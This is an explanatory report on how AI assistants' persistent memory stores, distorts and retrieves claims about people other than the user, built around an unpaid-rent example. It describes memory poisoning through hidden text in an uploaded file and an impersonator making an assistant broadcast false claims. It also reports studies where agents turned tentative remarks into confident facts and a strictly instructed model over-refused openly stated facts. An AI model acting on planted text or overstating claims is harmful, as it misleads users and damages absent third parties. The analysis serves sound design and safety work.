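# Keeping AI assistants' memory accurate about people other than the user

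## How claims about other people enter an assistant's memory

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now have persistent memory, which is text that an assistant stores in one conversation and can read in later ones. Developers offer it as a convenience, so a user who has explained her job once does not have to explain it again. But people who talk about their own lives also talk about other people. Someone who wants help with a difficult manager or a tenant in arrears has to describe that person, and the assistant can store that description too.

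The user is the person who holds the account and talks to the assistant. The subject is the person a claim is about, who is not the user and may never have used the assistant. The source is whoever or whatever supplied the claim, which is often the user but can also be another person, a document or a web page. An adverse claim is one that would count against the subject if someone believed it, such as an accusation of theft.

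Suppose that Maya lets out a flat. In March she asks her assistant to help her write an advertisement for it, and mentions that her last tenant, Daniel Ortiz, left owing three months' rent. The assistant saves a note of this. Eight months later, a friend who also lets out property receives an application from a Daniel Ortiz, and Maya asks the assistant whether the friend should accept him. The assistant finds the note from March and advises against renting to him. Maya is both the user and the source of the claim, while Daniel, its subject, has the most at stake in the note and is the least likely to learn that it exists.

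### Writing, retrieval and use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the working of persistent memory into three stages. Let *M* be the store of memories and *U* what the user puts into a conversation, meaning her question together with any document she attaches. The writing step *W* turns some of that input into new entries and adds them to the store:

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

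In a later conversation the user enters something new, *U*′. The retrieval step *R* picks out the entries that seem to bear on it, and the language model *G* produces an answer *y* from the new input and the retrieved entries:

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

In Maya's case, in March *W* writes the line about unpaid rent, in November *R* retrieves it, and *G* turns it into advice. Daniel can be harmed only if all three happen, so a false line that *R* never retrieves does him no harm, though it can stay in the store for as long as the account exists. Neither equation has a term for whether an entry is true.

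Retrieval can also bring up a claim about the wrong person. Pulipaka and colleagues note that many assistants retrieve by semantic similarity. Software converts the stored entries and the new question into lists of numbers and returns the entries closest to the question. A question about renting to Daniel Ortiz will be close to an entry about Daniel Ortiz's unpaid rent, even if the entry is about a different Daniel Ortiz.

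An assistant saves some memories because the user asks it to. If Maya types "remember that Daniel Ortiz owes me three months' rent", she knows that the note exists and has chosen its wording. The assistant saves other memories unprompted, from details that may be useful later. Maya mentioned Daniel in passing in March while writing an advertisement, and she may not know that the assistant saved the remark.

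Stored text also differs from what a model learns in training. A memory entry is a separate record, tied to one account, that the user can open and correct. Training on user data uses users' conversations or their ratings of answers to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It doesn't create a record about Daniel that anyone can open.

### What the current products store, and what users can delete

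OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two forms of memory. The older form is a list of separate memories, some that users asked ChatGPT to save and some that it saved as useful context. The newer form, "improved memory", continually updates a broader summary. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, so a claim about another person can come from an email that the user didn't write.

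Users can correct the memory summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. ChatGPT may also list the material it used for a personalised answer below that answer, but this list can also be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a topic less often but doesn't delete the original. To remove a saved detail completely, users have to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any copies in the summary, other chats, files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

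Claude saves memory as separate topics during a conversation. It remembers people in the user's work and life, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's announcement of the current design, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives the harmless example of Claude remembering who the user's manager is and how she likes updates written. Users can read, edit or delete each topic in their settings. By default Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores some things, such as criminal history, even on request, but neither list includes unpaid rent.

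In the newer version of Claude's memory, entries from a deleted chat stay until the user deletes them too, so a claim about another person can outlast the conversation that would explain it. The older version, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, removes deleted conversations from its summary. A claim could also move from another company's assistant to Claude without the conversation around it, because users can import memories. Anthropic suggests a prompt for this that asks the old assistant to list every entry with its content and, where available, the date it was saved.

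Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, describes Gemini's newer equivalent, a page that sorts what Gemini has stored into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or delete the details and view a history of changes. Google officially restricts the feature to adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country. The summary draws on two kinds of material that Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* distinguishes: the user's instructions, which remain until she deletes them, and "personalised insights" that Gemini generates from her past chats.

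Subscribers can also connect Gmail, Google Photos and other Google apps. Google says Gemini can draw insights from these apps about the user's relationships and the "people in your world". Removing something that came from a connected app takes two steps, because the information may remain in a past chat after the user disconnects the app, and in the app after the user deletes the chat. Google acknowledges that to summarise an email from a named contact, Gemini has to process personal data about that contact.

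Deletion may also work less well than the help pages suggest. In July 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, found that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). All three companies have changed their memory features since, so her finding may not hold for the current versions. Deleting a memory also doesn't undo other uses of the same words. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user leaves the training setting on, and Google keeps for up to three years any chats that human reviewers have read, even if the user deletes her copy.

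Maya can correct the line about Daniel in her memory settings if she thinks to look for it and wants it corrected, but Daniel cannot open those settings. People covered by laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may have the right to ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses, but Daniel would first have to learn that a response about him existed.

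### What 2,050 real memories contain

Outsiders seldom see what assistants store. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it for research. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The donors came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the rest in Europe.

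ChatGPT wrote its memories through an internal tool called "bio". Dash and colleagues searched the donated logs for that tool's confirmation messages and traced each one to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 donors. The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 user messages, so roughly one message in eleven led to an entry.

To find out who initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request. ChatGPT appears to have created the other 96% on its own. The search would miss requests worded in other ways, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result. This is uncomfortable for the people described in these notes, because it suggests that ChatGPT saves most notes without even the user deciding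 that it should.

The figure for personal data is less certain. Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, most often health data. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time on average. Names were the most common kind of personal data, but the researchers did not separate users' own names from other people's, so it is unknown how many of the 2,050 entries concern someone other than the user.

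Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what the user had said. This third figure is based on word overlap, not accuracy. It measures the share of the words in an entry that also occur in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap falls to 47% when the entry is compared only with the message that triggered it.

An entry can reuse words from the user's history and still change their meaning, so the researchers also had GPT-4o rate how well each entry followed from that history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one low-rated case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. In another, a user asked it to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation, and ChatGPT stored a job that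 the user's message had not mentioned. Some entries were rated low because they came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o had not seen.

All of these tests compare a memory only with what the user wrote. If a user wrote that her former tenant Daniel Ortiz left owing three months' rent, an entry repeating the claim would earn the top rating even if Daniel had paid. This is a reasonable way to study how faithfully ChatGPT portrays its users, which was the study's aim, because a user's word is usually good evidence about her own job or tastes. Her word about a former tenant is one side of a story, and the study did not measure the accuracy of claims about other people.

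### How people who never use the assistant become involved

Maya's aside shows only one of the ways that claims about other people enter an assistant's memory. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to September 2026 on assistants built on large language models (LLMs). They began with 4,086 database records and ended with 58 studies, more than half of them preprints. To be included, a study had to show that an assistant designed around one user came to involve other people, and that this created an identifiable risk.

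Most of this research is about people who deal with the assistant in some way, such as relatives who share an account or colleagues who receive messages that it writes. Chen and colleagues recorded 123 instances of another person's involvement and classed 100 of them as direct. In 15 more, the person was near an assistant's microphone or camera while it was running, or was exposed to what the assistant said or did. In the remaining eight, the person was involved only because information about them appeared in a user's emails, messages, documents or instructions, as in Daniel's situation. The counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, and the reviewers caution that they do not estimate how often anything happens in real use.

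An assistant can store a claim about someone that nobody made. According to research that Chen and colleagues cite, agents with access to a user's messages, emails, calendar and documents can combine scattered details into sensitive inferences about people the user knows. For example, an assistant might combine a reminder about late rent with a calendar entry for a locksmith and store that Maya evicted Daniel, which could surprise both of them.

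The direct routes also matter to subjects because they widen the audience for a claim. In shared memory systems, information from one person remained available when somebody else used the assistant later. If Maya shares an account with a business partner, the partner may get the advice about Daniel without hearing, or even knowing about, the story behind it. Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which an impersonator caused an assistant to broadcast false claims about another person, so the claims reached other people without anyone having to ask a question.

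### Five versions of the claim about Daniel Ortiz

Maya's assistant holds one short line: former tenant Daniel Ortiz left owing three months' rent. Quite different histories could lie behind it.

1. **True.** Daniel stopped paying, moved out and never settled the debt.
2. **Mistaken.** Daniel paid, but into an account that Maya no longer checks. She sincerely believes that he owes her the money.
3. **Malicious.** Daniel paid and Maya knows it. He had reported her to the city over a broken boiler, and she wants him to have trouble renting again.
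4. **Planted by a document.** Maya never mentioned any debt. She asked the assistant to summarise a file, and text hidden in the file caused it to store the line, an attack known as memory poisoning.
5. **About a different Daniel Ortiz.** Maya's tenant did leave owing rent, but the man who has applied to her friend is someone else with the same name.

The stored words can be identical in all five cases. The differences lie outside the memory, in bank statements, Maya's motives, the hidden text of a file, or the applicant's identity. The cases also differ in when the error occurs. In the mistaken, malicious and planted versions, the assistant stores a false claim. In the version with two men of the same name, the assistant stored a true claim and later retrieved it for the wrong person, so no amount of care in March would have made the November answer right.

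Keeping such claims out of memory is harder to defend when they are true. Maya's friend has a real interest in knowing that an applicant left his last home owing three months' rent, and an assistant that discards the claim protects Daniel but leaves the friend without that information. Even a true claim can become outdated, though. If Daniel pays Maya back in June and she never mentions it to the assistant, a note that was accurate in March is misleading by November.

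### The same roles in credit reporting

Lenders and landlords in the United States have long made decisions about people from files that those people did not write, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) has regulated the practice since 1970. A furnisher, such as a lender or debt collector, supplies information about a consumer to a credit bureau. The bureau compiles it into a file and sells reports to users, such as landlords, who base decisions on them. Daniel is like the consumer, Maya is like the furnisher in March, and she and her friend are like the report users in November. The company that runs the assistant holds the file, as a bureau does. This comparison is only about roles and leaves open whether the law applies to such a company. The assistant's case also differs in two ways. A furnisher is normally a business with account records, while Maya may have only her recollection.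 And a credit bureau arranges its files by consumer, so Daniel can look in one place for what it holds on him, but an assistant's memory is arranged by user, so a claim about him could be in the account of anyone who has mentioned him.

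## Leaving accusations out of memory or limiting their use

The simplest way to protect Daniel is never to save the note about his rent. The assistant could still use Maya's remark in March while helping her write the advertisement, without saving anything about him. If the writing step leaves out the claim, the retrieval step cannot return it in November. This works regardless of why the note would have misled her friend.

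The best argument for this is that Daniel cannot respond to the accusation. If Maya sued him for the rent, he could show the court his bank statements. If she complained about him over dinner, her friend would at least know she was hearing one side and could ask questions. But Daniel can't contest a line stored in someone else's account, and by November the friend hears it as advice from an assistant rather than a landlord's complaint.

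Users can also copy their saved memories into another company's assistant, and a false claim must then be corrected in each copy. Not saving the claim avoids this problem.

Maya loses less than it might seem without a saved note, because she still remembers Daniel and can warn her friend herself or tell the assistant again in November. By then she may know that he paid in June, which a note of what she believed in March wouldn't include.

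### When a claim is worth keeping

The weak point in this argument is that some accusations are true and useful. How often they have to be true before an assistant should keep them depends on what is at stake on each side. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is false, *H* the harm if someone uses a false claim, and *B* the benefit of having kept a true one. Leaving the claim out has a value of zero. Keeping it has an expected value of

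(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*

which is above zero only if

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a false note makes Daniel lose a home, a true one saves the friend some trouble and money, and the harm is nine times the benefit. The limit is then *B*/(*B* + 9*B*), or 10%, so the assistant should keep the note only if it is less than 10% likely to be false. If the harm and benefit were equal, the limit would be 50%.

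The chance that anyone will use the note doesn't affect the calculation if it is the same for true and false claims. But false claims may be more likely to be used, since a user who invents an accusation probably means to use it, and that would lower the limit. The probability *q* must also be the chance that the claim is false of the person it is used against, or the rule would miss the second Daniel Ortiz.

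Maya and her friend receive the benefit, *B*, while Daniel, who is not a customer, bears the harm, *H*. A developer that judged its memory feature only by user satisfaction would in effect set *H* to zero and keep everything.

The rule is hard to apply because an assistant that has only Maya's sentence has little basis for estimating *q*. Someone who puts the harm at nine times the benefit therefore has a reason to leave accusations out by default, since the assistant cannot tell whether *q* for a given accusation is under the limit.

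### What developers tell assistants not to remember

Developers choose what to keep out of memory by topic, mostly to protect the user's own privacy. Anthropic has the most detailed list. Claude never saves criminal history, government identity numbers, financial account numbers, immigration status or anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic says this is to protect the user's safety and privacy. Claude tells the user when it declines to save something for these reasons.

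According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, on its own initiative, but ChatGPT may save it if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI has had this rule since it launched the memory feature in 2024, when its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* gave "your health details" as the example. OpenAI now warns that sensitive information can still appear in memory if users share it.

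Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, does not remember "demographic or other sensitive data". Google's aim for Gemini is looser. According to its *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (January 2026), Gemini should avoid making assumptions about matters like the user's health unless she raises them. Google acknowledges that when the Memory setting is on, Gemini may still use sensitive information from her chats to personalise its answers.

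It is unclear how far any of this protects other people. Anthropic does not say whether its exclusions apply to the people in a user's life. Claude might refuse to save that a user's ex-husband has a conviction, or it might apply the rule only to the user's own record. Google asks users to get permission before they record other people or use their faces and voices in Gemini, but that request does not cover the sentence Maya typed.

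OpenAI's exception for explicit requests also makes more sense for the user's own secrets than for accusations. Maya can decide that she wants ChatGPT to remember her diabetes, but she can't consent on Daniel's behalf. If she is acting maliciously, she is also the person most likely to type "remember this". The rule would be better at keeping casual remarks out of memory, since Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. But unpaid rent may not count as sensitive, so the rule might not apply to it at all.

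A claim that an assistant leaves out of memory can also remain in the user's past chats. Anthropic lets Claude search them on paid plans, so Claude could find Maya's remark in the March conversation even if it had saved no note. An incognito chat would prevent that, because Claude saves it neither to memory nor to the chat history. But Maya would have to think to open one before she mentioned Daniel, and she has little reason to.

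### Wikipedia's rule on living people

Wikipedia's policy *Biographies of living persons* protects the person under discussion by telling editors to remove contentious material about a living person immediately and without discussion if it has no source or a poor one. Editors do not have to show that a claim is false before they delete it. The policy applies to every page of the site, including the pages where editors talk to each other, and anyone who wants to restore the material has to show that it meets the policy.

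Under the policy, editors also may not use self-published sources, such as personal blogs, for claims about anyone other than the author. If a person is not a public figure, editors should seriously consider leaving out any suggestion of a crime unless a court has convicted the person.

An assistant applying this standard would delete the note about Daniel at once, because only Maya's word supports it. It would keep a note that her manager prefers written updates, because nobody is likely to contest that. The assistant could therefore drop accusations and still remember the people in a user's life.

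But Wikipedia can require published sources because it mostly covers people and events that others have written about. Anyone is unlikely to publish an article about Maya's former tenant, so the same requirement would remove almost every adverse claim from a personal memory, including the true ones. Wikipedia also has good reason to be stricter. A false accusation there can reach readers all over the world, so *H* in the break-even rule is higher than for Maya's note, and *B* is lower because an encyclopedia loses little by omitting a doubtful accusation.

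### How credit reporting limits old and irrelevant claims

Before the FCRA, credit bureaus held a good deal of material like Maya's remark. Their files could include "character" information, meaning what neighbours or employers thought of a person. James Andrews, a professor of business administration, argues in The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* that the Act quickly drove this material out without Congress having to ban it. The Act required bureaus to disclose their sources, follow procedures to ensure accuracy, and reinvestigate items that consumers disputed. If they could not confirm an item, they could only delete or flag it, and a neighbour's opinion is hard to confirm. Andrews says the bureaus adapted without the disruption that critics had predicted.

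His essay is a short opinion piece in favour of a similar law for AI, so it is weak evidence of how completely the practice ended. The Act still allows reports based on interviews with neighbours, subject to a rule on confirming adverse ones. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that even without a ban, a developer might stop storing accusations if it had to check each one.

The Act also limits how long bureaus may report what remains. Under the U.S. Code, they must leave most adverse items out of reports after seven years. They may report bankruptcies for ten years, and lawsuits, civil judgments and arrests for seven years or until the legal time limit for suing runs out, whichever is longer. They may report criminal convictions indefinitely, though before 1998 the limit was seven years. When an unpaid account goes to a debt collector, the seven years start 180 days after the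 missed payments began, so a creditor can't restart the period by passing the debt to another collector.

This limit applies to reporting, and a bureau may keep the old item on file. The item can still appear in reports for loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more and for jobs that pay at least $75,000. Congress last raised those amounts in 1996, and inflation has since brought many more jobs within the exception. The national bureaus must also wait until a year after the treatment to report a medical debt that they know is a veteran's.

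A separate provision, U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, lists the only circumstances in which a bureau may supply a report. These include lending, employment, insurance, some government licences and court orders. The list also covers a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer started, such as an application to rent a flat. Anyone who obtains a report must certify the purpose, and may not obtain or use it for one outside the list. An employer also needs the consumer's written permission.

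### An expiry date and a purpose limit for Maya's note

An assistant could borrow both limits by attaching two things to each adverse claim *e*: the date of the event, *t*ₑ, and a set of permitted purposes, *P*ₑ. At time *t*, and for purpose *p*, the retrieval step would return the claim only if

*t* − *t*ₑ ≤ *T* and *p* ∈ *P*ₑ

where *T* is the maximum age.

Seven years would be far too long for *T* here. A lender reports on an account every month and will normally record a payment, but Maya may never mention Daniel again. The break-even rule can help set a shorter period, because *q* rises as a note gets older. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the note was false to begin with, and that each month 1% of the tenants who still owe rent settle up without the assistant hearing of it. The chance that the note is false or out of date is then just under 10% after five months and over 10% after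 six. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%, so the note from March should expire by September, two months before the friend asks about Daniel. If the harm is only four times the benefit, the limit is 20% and the note could last for 17 months. These figures are invented, but they show that a reasonable expiry date depends heavily on the stakes and on how quickly the facts change.

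An accusation's expiry period has to run from the date of the alleged event, as in credit reporting. If it ran from the last time the assistant rewrote its summary, every update would restart it. An expiry date also doesn't correct a claim that was false from the start, and only shortens the time in which the claim can do damage.

A purpose limit would let the assistant use the note to help Maya write to Daniel about the money, but require it to refuse when she asks on behalf of a friend. This is narrower than the American list, which would allow a landlord to check an applicant's credit. But credit bureaus have duties of accuracy and must handle disputes, and Maya's assistant offers Daniel neither protection.

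There is a good reason to treat the two uses differently. If Maya writes to Daniel, he finds out about the claim and can reply with proof that he paid, so a false note does him little harm. If she advises her friend, he may only learn that somebody else got the flat. With some made-up ratios of harm to benefit, the rule gives a different limit for each use of the same note:

| Use of the note | *H* as a multiple of *B* | Use it only if *q* is below |
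|---|---|---|
| Helping Maya write to Daniel about the debt | 1 | 50% |
| Advising Maya on whether to rent to him again | 4 | 20% |
| Advising her friend | 9 | 10% |
| Adding him to a list that local landlords share | 99 | 1% |

The purpose is hard to know because an assistant has to infer it from the conversation. A lender, by contrast, certifies why it wants a report and can face legal consequences if it lies. Maya could ask the assistant whether *she* should rent to Daniel and pass on the answer.

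### Users who need the assistant to remember

Leaving accusations out does the most harm to people who are in danger from the person they accuse. A woman might tell her assistant that her former husband was violent, then months later ask it to help arrange a time for him to collect the children. If the assistant remembers the violence, it can suggest a public place or a handover through a relative. Otherwise, it may propose that he come to the house. Similarly, a man who lost his savings to a caller posing as a bank official might ask for help with a new message from the same caller. He may not recognise the name, and an assistant with no record of the fraud could help him pay again.

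Perhaps no court has heard either claim, but the balance of harm and benefit is very different from that in Daniel's case. If the former husband is innocent, a handover in a public place does him little harm. If the benefit of a true warning is nine times the harm of a false one, the limit rises to 90%, and the assistant should keep even a rather doubtful claim. A blanket exclusion would be badly wrong in these cases. Having to explain the violence again in every conversation is also a burden, and Anthropic says it lets users switch sensitive topics on to spare them that sort of repetition.

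Rules based on topic can make this worse. If Anthropic's ban on storing criminal history extends to people other than the user, the woman could not have Claude save her former husband's assault conviction even if she asked. Yet a conviction is among the best supported accusations, and American law lets credit bureaus report it indefinitely.

In these cases, limiting how the assistant uses an accusation works better than leaving it out of memory, because the assistant could use it to protect the user while declining to repeat it to an employer or a landlord. But an abusive partner with access to the user's phone could still open the memory settings and read what she has said about him.

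### Whether models can follow such limits

All of this assumes that a model can tell whom a piece of information concerns and when to hold it back. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities with 97 invented scenarios in which one person is about to share something that also exposes others, such as a group photo, a contact list or meeting notes. Eight open models answered questions about each scenario, with each question worded in five different ways.

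Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% at naming the others involved. Five scored below 77% at judging whether the information was appropriate to share. The two largest models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family judged this correctly at least 91% of the time, but often failed to name the people whom sharing would affect. A filter for accusations could not rely on such judgments, because it has to identify whose name is attached to the claim.

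All eight models date from 2024, so current assistants may well do better. The models only answered questions, and Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's answers about privacy did not reliably predict its behaviour when it carried out tasks. Sharing was inappropriate in every scenario, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The test therefore cannot detect a model that withholds too much information.

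That opposite error appears in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, October 2026), an experiment using scripted conversations in which two people share a virtual room with an AI agent. Each person had a profile of eight facts, only four of which came up in the conversation. One person then asked the agent about the other. When the model qwen3.6 had only the questioner's profile, it revealed an unsaid fact about the other person in 3.3% of its answers, presumably by lucky guesses. When it had both profiles, it did so in 45.3%.

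The researchers had not told the model to keep anything private, so they repeated the questions with two different instructions. A mild one told it to use only what a person had said aloud. A strict one added that each profile was confidential to its owner, and that the model should say it did not know when someone asked about anything unsaid. They tested both on 80 questions about unsaid facts and 40 about facts that the person had already mentioned in front of everyone:

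| Instruction | Revealed an unsaid fact | Answered about an already public fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Mild | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Strict | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The strict instruction prevented most of the leaks, but it also made the model refuse 22 questions it had previously answered from the open conversation. The mild instruction did much less harm, and the fall from 75.0% to 61.5% could be chance because there were so few questions. However, it prevented only about half of the leaks.

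The experiment used one fairly small model and invented people, with the profiles in the model's instructions rather than in a stored memory. The facts were also true and mostly harmless, such as how someone spends her evenings, so the experiment did not test accusations. Even so, it gives a reason not to rely on a sentence in the prompt to enforce a purpose limit, since the wording that protected people best also stopped the model from repeating what they had said openly. An expiry date is easier to enforce, because ordinary software can check the date and withhold an expired note before it reaches the model.

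## Keeping the claim with a record of who made it

The assistant could also record that the accusation came from Maya. The note would then read "Maya said on 3 March that Daniel Ortiz left owing three months' rent" instead of "Daniel Ortiz left owing three months' rent". The assistant can still use the information, and anyone who opens the note can see that it is one landlord's account.

The longer note is also less likely to be false. If Maya is mistaken or lying, the short note is wrong, but the longer one is accurate because she did say it. It also stays accurate if Daniel pays in June. The longer note is false only in the case of the planted claim, because Maya never mentioned a debt. An accurate note would instead name the file she uploaded as the source.

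But her friend wants to know whether an applicant pays his rent, not what Maya said in March. The longer wording protects Daniel only if the attribution survives every time software rewrites the note before November, and if the language model that reads the note in November gives the claim less weight as a result. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt both.

### What the record should contain

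A useful record needs more than a name:

| Field | Entry for Maya's claim | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Maya, the user | Separates her word from a document's text or the assistant's own guess |
| Date of the claim | 3 March | Shows how old the information is |
| Date of the event | When Daniel moved out | Starts the expiry period |
| Basis | First-hand | Would be "hearsay" if her letting agent had told her |
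| Status | Unconfirmed | Can change to "confirmed", "disputed" or "corrected" |
| Evidence | Link to her message | Lets a reader check the original wording |
| Corrections | None yet | Would link to a later message that he had paid |

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, propose a similar record, in which every memory carries its source, a list of who may retrieve it, a history of how it came about and a version number. The system must authenticate the source before it stores anything, and an auditor must be able to trace each entry back through every summary and merger to the event that produced it. A record of an accusation must also show whether the source knew the matter first-hand and whether anyone has confirmed it. Their scheme is concerned with security, and none of its four fields covers either point.

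One working system enforces the link to the evidence. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, keep word-for-word passages from a conversation apart from the claims that a model derives from them. If *S* is the set of passages and sup(*x*) the passages that support a claim *x*, the system accepts the claim only if

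∅ ≠ sup(*x*) ⊆ *S*

Every claim must point to at least one real passage. The model that answers a question receives the claim and its passages together, along with an instruction to report when the evidence is insufficient. On a test of 400 questions about 20 long conversations, this design scored 48.3 on average, against 40.7 for the best of five other memory systems. On questions about contradictory statements it scored 32.3 against 20.6, which is still poor. The test did not involve accusations, and the rule guarantees only that somebody said something, so Maya's claim would satisfy it whether or not Daniel had paid.

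Recording the source can help even if nobody ever checks a claim. Suppose an assistant holds 100 accusations. Users made 80 of them first-hand, and 10% of those are false. The other 20 came from documents, and half of those are false. Overall, 18% are false. If the harm from a false claim is four times the benefit of a true one, the break-even limit is 20%, so an assistant that cannot tell the two groups apart should use them all, for a net benefit of

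82*B* − 18 × 4*B* = 10*B*

An assistant that knows the sources can drop the 20 claims from documents and do much better:

72*B* − 8 × 4*B* = 40*B*

The figures are invented, but the gain is real whenever some sources are much less reliable than others.

The corrections field is hard to maintain because a claim can spread into summaries. Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra that records which messages each memory drew on, and makes the memory unreadable if the user deletes one of those messages. In a test on ten conversations, deleting 1% of the messages made 73.0% of the derived memories unreadable when the system had summarised whole sessions at once, compared with 3.8% when it had summarised four messages at a time. An assistant can therefore correct Maya's claim without losing much else if it keeps the claim in a separate short note rather than blending it into a summary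 of her year as a landlord.

### How the attribution gets lost

Suppose Maya had been less certain. On 3 March she types that, according to her letting agent, Daniel probably still owes three months' rent. The assistant saves this as "Daniel Ortiz owes three months' rent". In the summer it merges several notes into a summary that includes "Maya has had trouble with tenants who don't pay, such as Daniel Ortiz". In November the retrieval step returns that sentence without the date or source stored beside it, and the model tells her friend that Daniel has a history of not paying rent.

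The writing step left out the letting agent and the word "probably". Summarising then turned one debt into a habit, and retrieval omitted the date. None of this required bad faith, because each step only made the text shorter or tidier. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) draws a parallel with the "sleeper effect" in psychology, in which a claim from an unreliable source keeps its influence after people have forgotten that the source was unreliable.

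In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents lose the source of a claim when they write it to memory. They ran 1,600 scripted tasks on each combination of 16 models and two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user put forward a claim over five messages and the agent decided whether to write it down. The researchers then opened a new chat and asked three neutral questions to which the claim might be relevant. In 25.0% of annotated runs, the agent's note left out the source. In 38.8%, it presented the claim as a settled preference, fact or procedure, with more authority than the user had given it. When the agent had agreed to remember or apply the claim, those figures rose to 53.5% and 75.2%.

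Whether the agent kept a claim depended heavily on its wording. Under Hermes-Agent, agents saved 74% of claims the user wrote as a note, but only 23% of the same claims phrased as a personal opinion. A malicious user who knows this can present an accusation as a note to save. However, the researchers did not test accusations as such, because the claims in this study were mostly opinions, preferences and views on social situations.

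In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how mem0 and LangMem, two products that developers use to give agents a memory, stored claims about a named person other than the user. In one test conversation, a user tentatively mentioned that Alice had been promoted to administrator, and mem0 recorded without qualification that her clearance was "admin". Both products turned the remark into a confident fact every time, while a simpler store that kept each message word for word never did. Both products used the same language model to extract facts, so the fault may lie partly with that model.

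Further rewriting introduces more errors. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed memories as two models repeatedly merged and rewrote them. They counted how often a memory's timing changed and how often its certainty did, as when a plan became something that had happened. With Google's Gemma, 8.4% of memories had the wrong timing and 15.8% the wrong certainty when the model first wrote them. By the fourth round, the figures were 69.7% and 78.1%, and with Alibaba's Qwen both exceeded 90%. The set of memories changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

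### Whether the original conversation supports the note

The evidence link is meant to let anyone catch such changes by comparing the note with what the user typed. In their main experiment, DerivAudit, Liu and Zhao tested how well this works on 400 unedited memories from two collections of long conversations. Each memory came with citations to the passages behind it. They first checked the memory against those passages, then searched the earlier conversation for up to 12 more.

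The citations alone did not support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. The wider search found support for about 60% of these, so many sound memories just had incomplete citations, but between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. For example, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and had supportive friends, but the stored memory described her as already building the academy with her friends' support for the project. This sort of error is easy to miss because both parts of the memory resembled something in the conversation.

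Two language models labeled each memory as supported or unsupported, and a human review of a sample matched the labels 96% of the time. A failed search for support doesn't prove that the conversation contained none, so the figure of 17% to 21% is an estimate. Like the ratings by Dash and colleagues, it measures whether memories are faithful to the conversation, not whether they are true.

Liu and Zhao then asked three mid-sized open models to decide which memories to keep. Even when given the wider history, the models kept 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones. When the researchers also asked them to confirm four extra details, all of them true, the share of valid memories Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. A developer who relied on such a check could lose most of the valid memories or keep most of the unsupported ones, depending on how detailed it was.

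Letting the assistant consult the original when it is about to use a note may work better. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent could solve without a memory but failed with one. In 52% of these failures, the agent failed because it followed a memory. In one example, it followed a stored rule even though the record of its own earlier work contradicted the rule. An agent that can open that record might notice the contradiction. In November, Maya's assistant could go back to the message of 3 March and find the words "according to my letting agent".

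### Claims that nobody made

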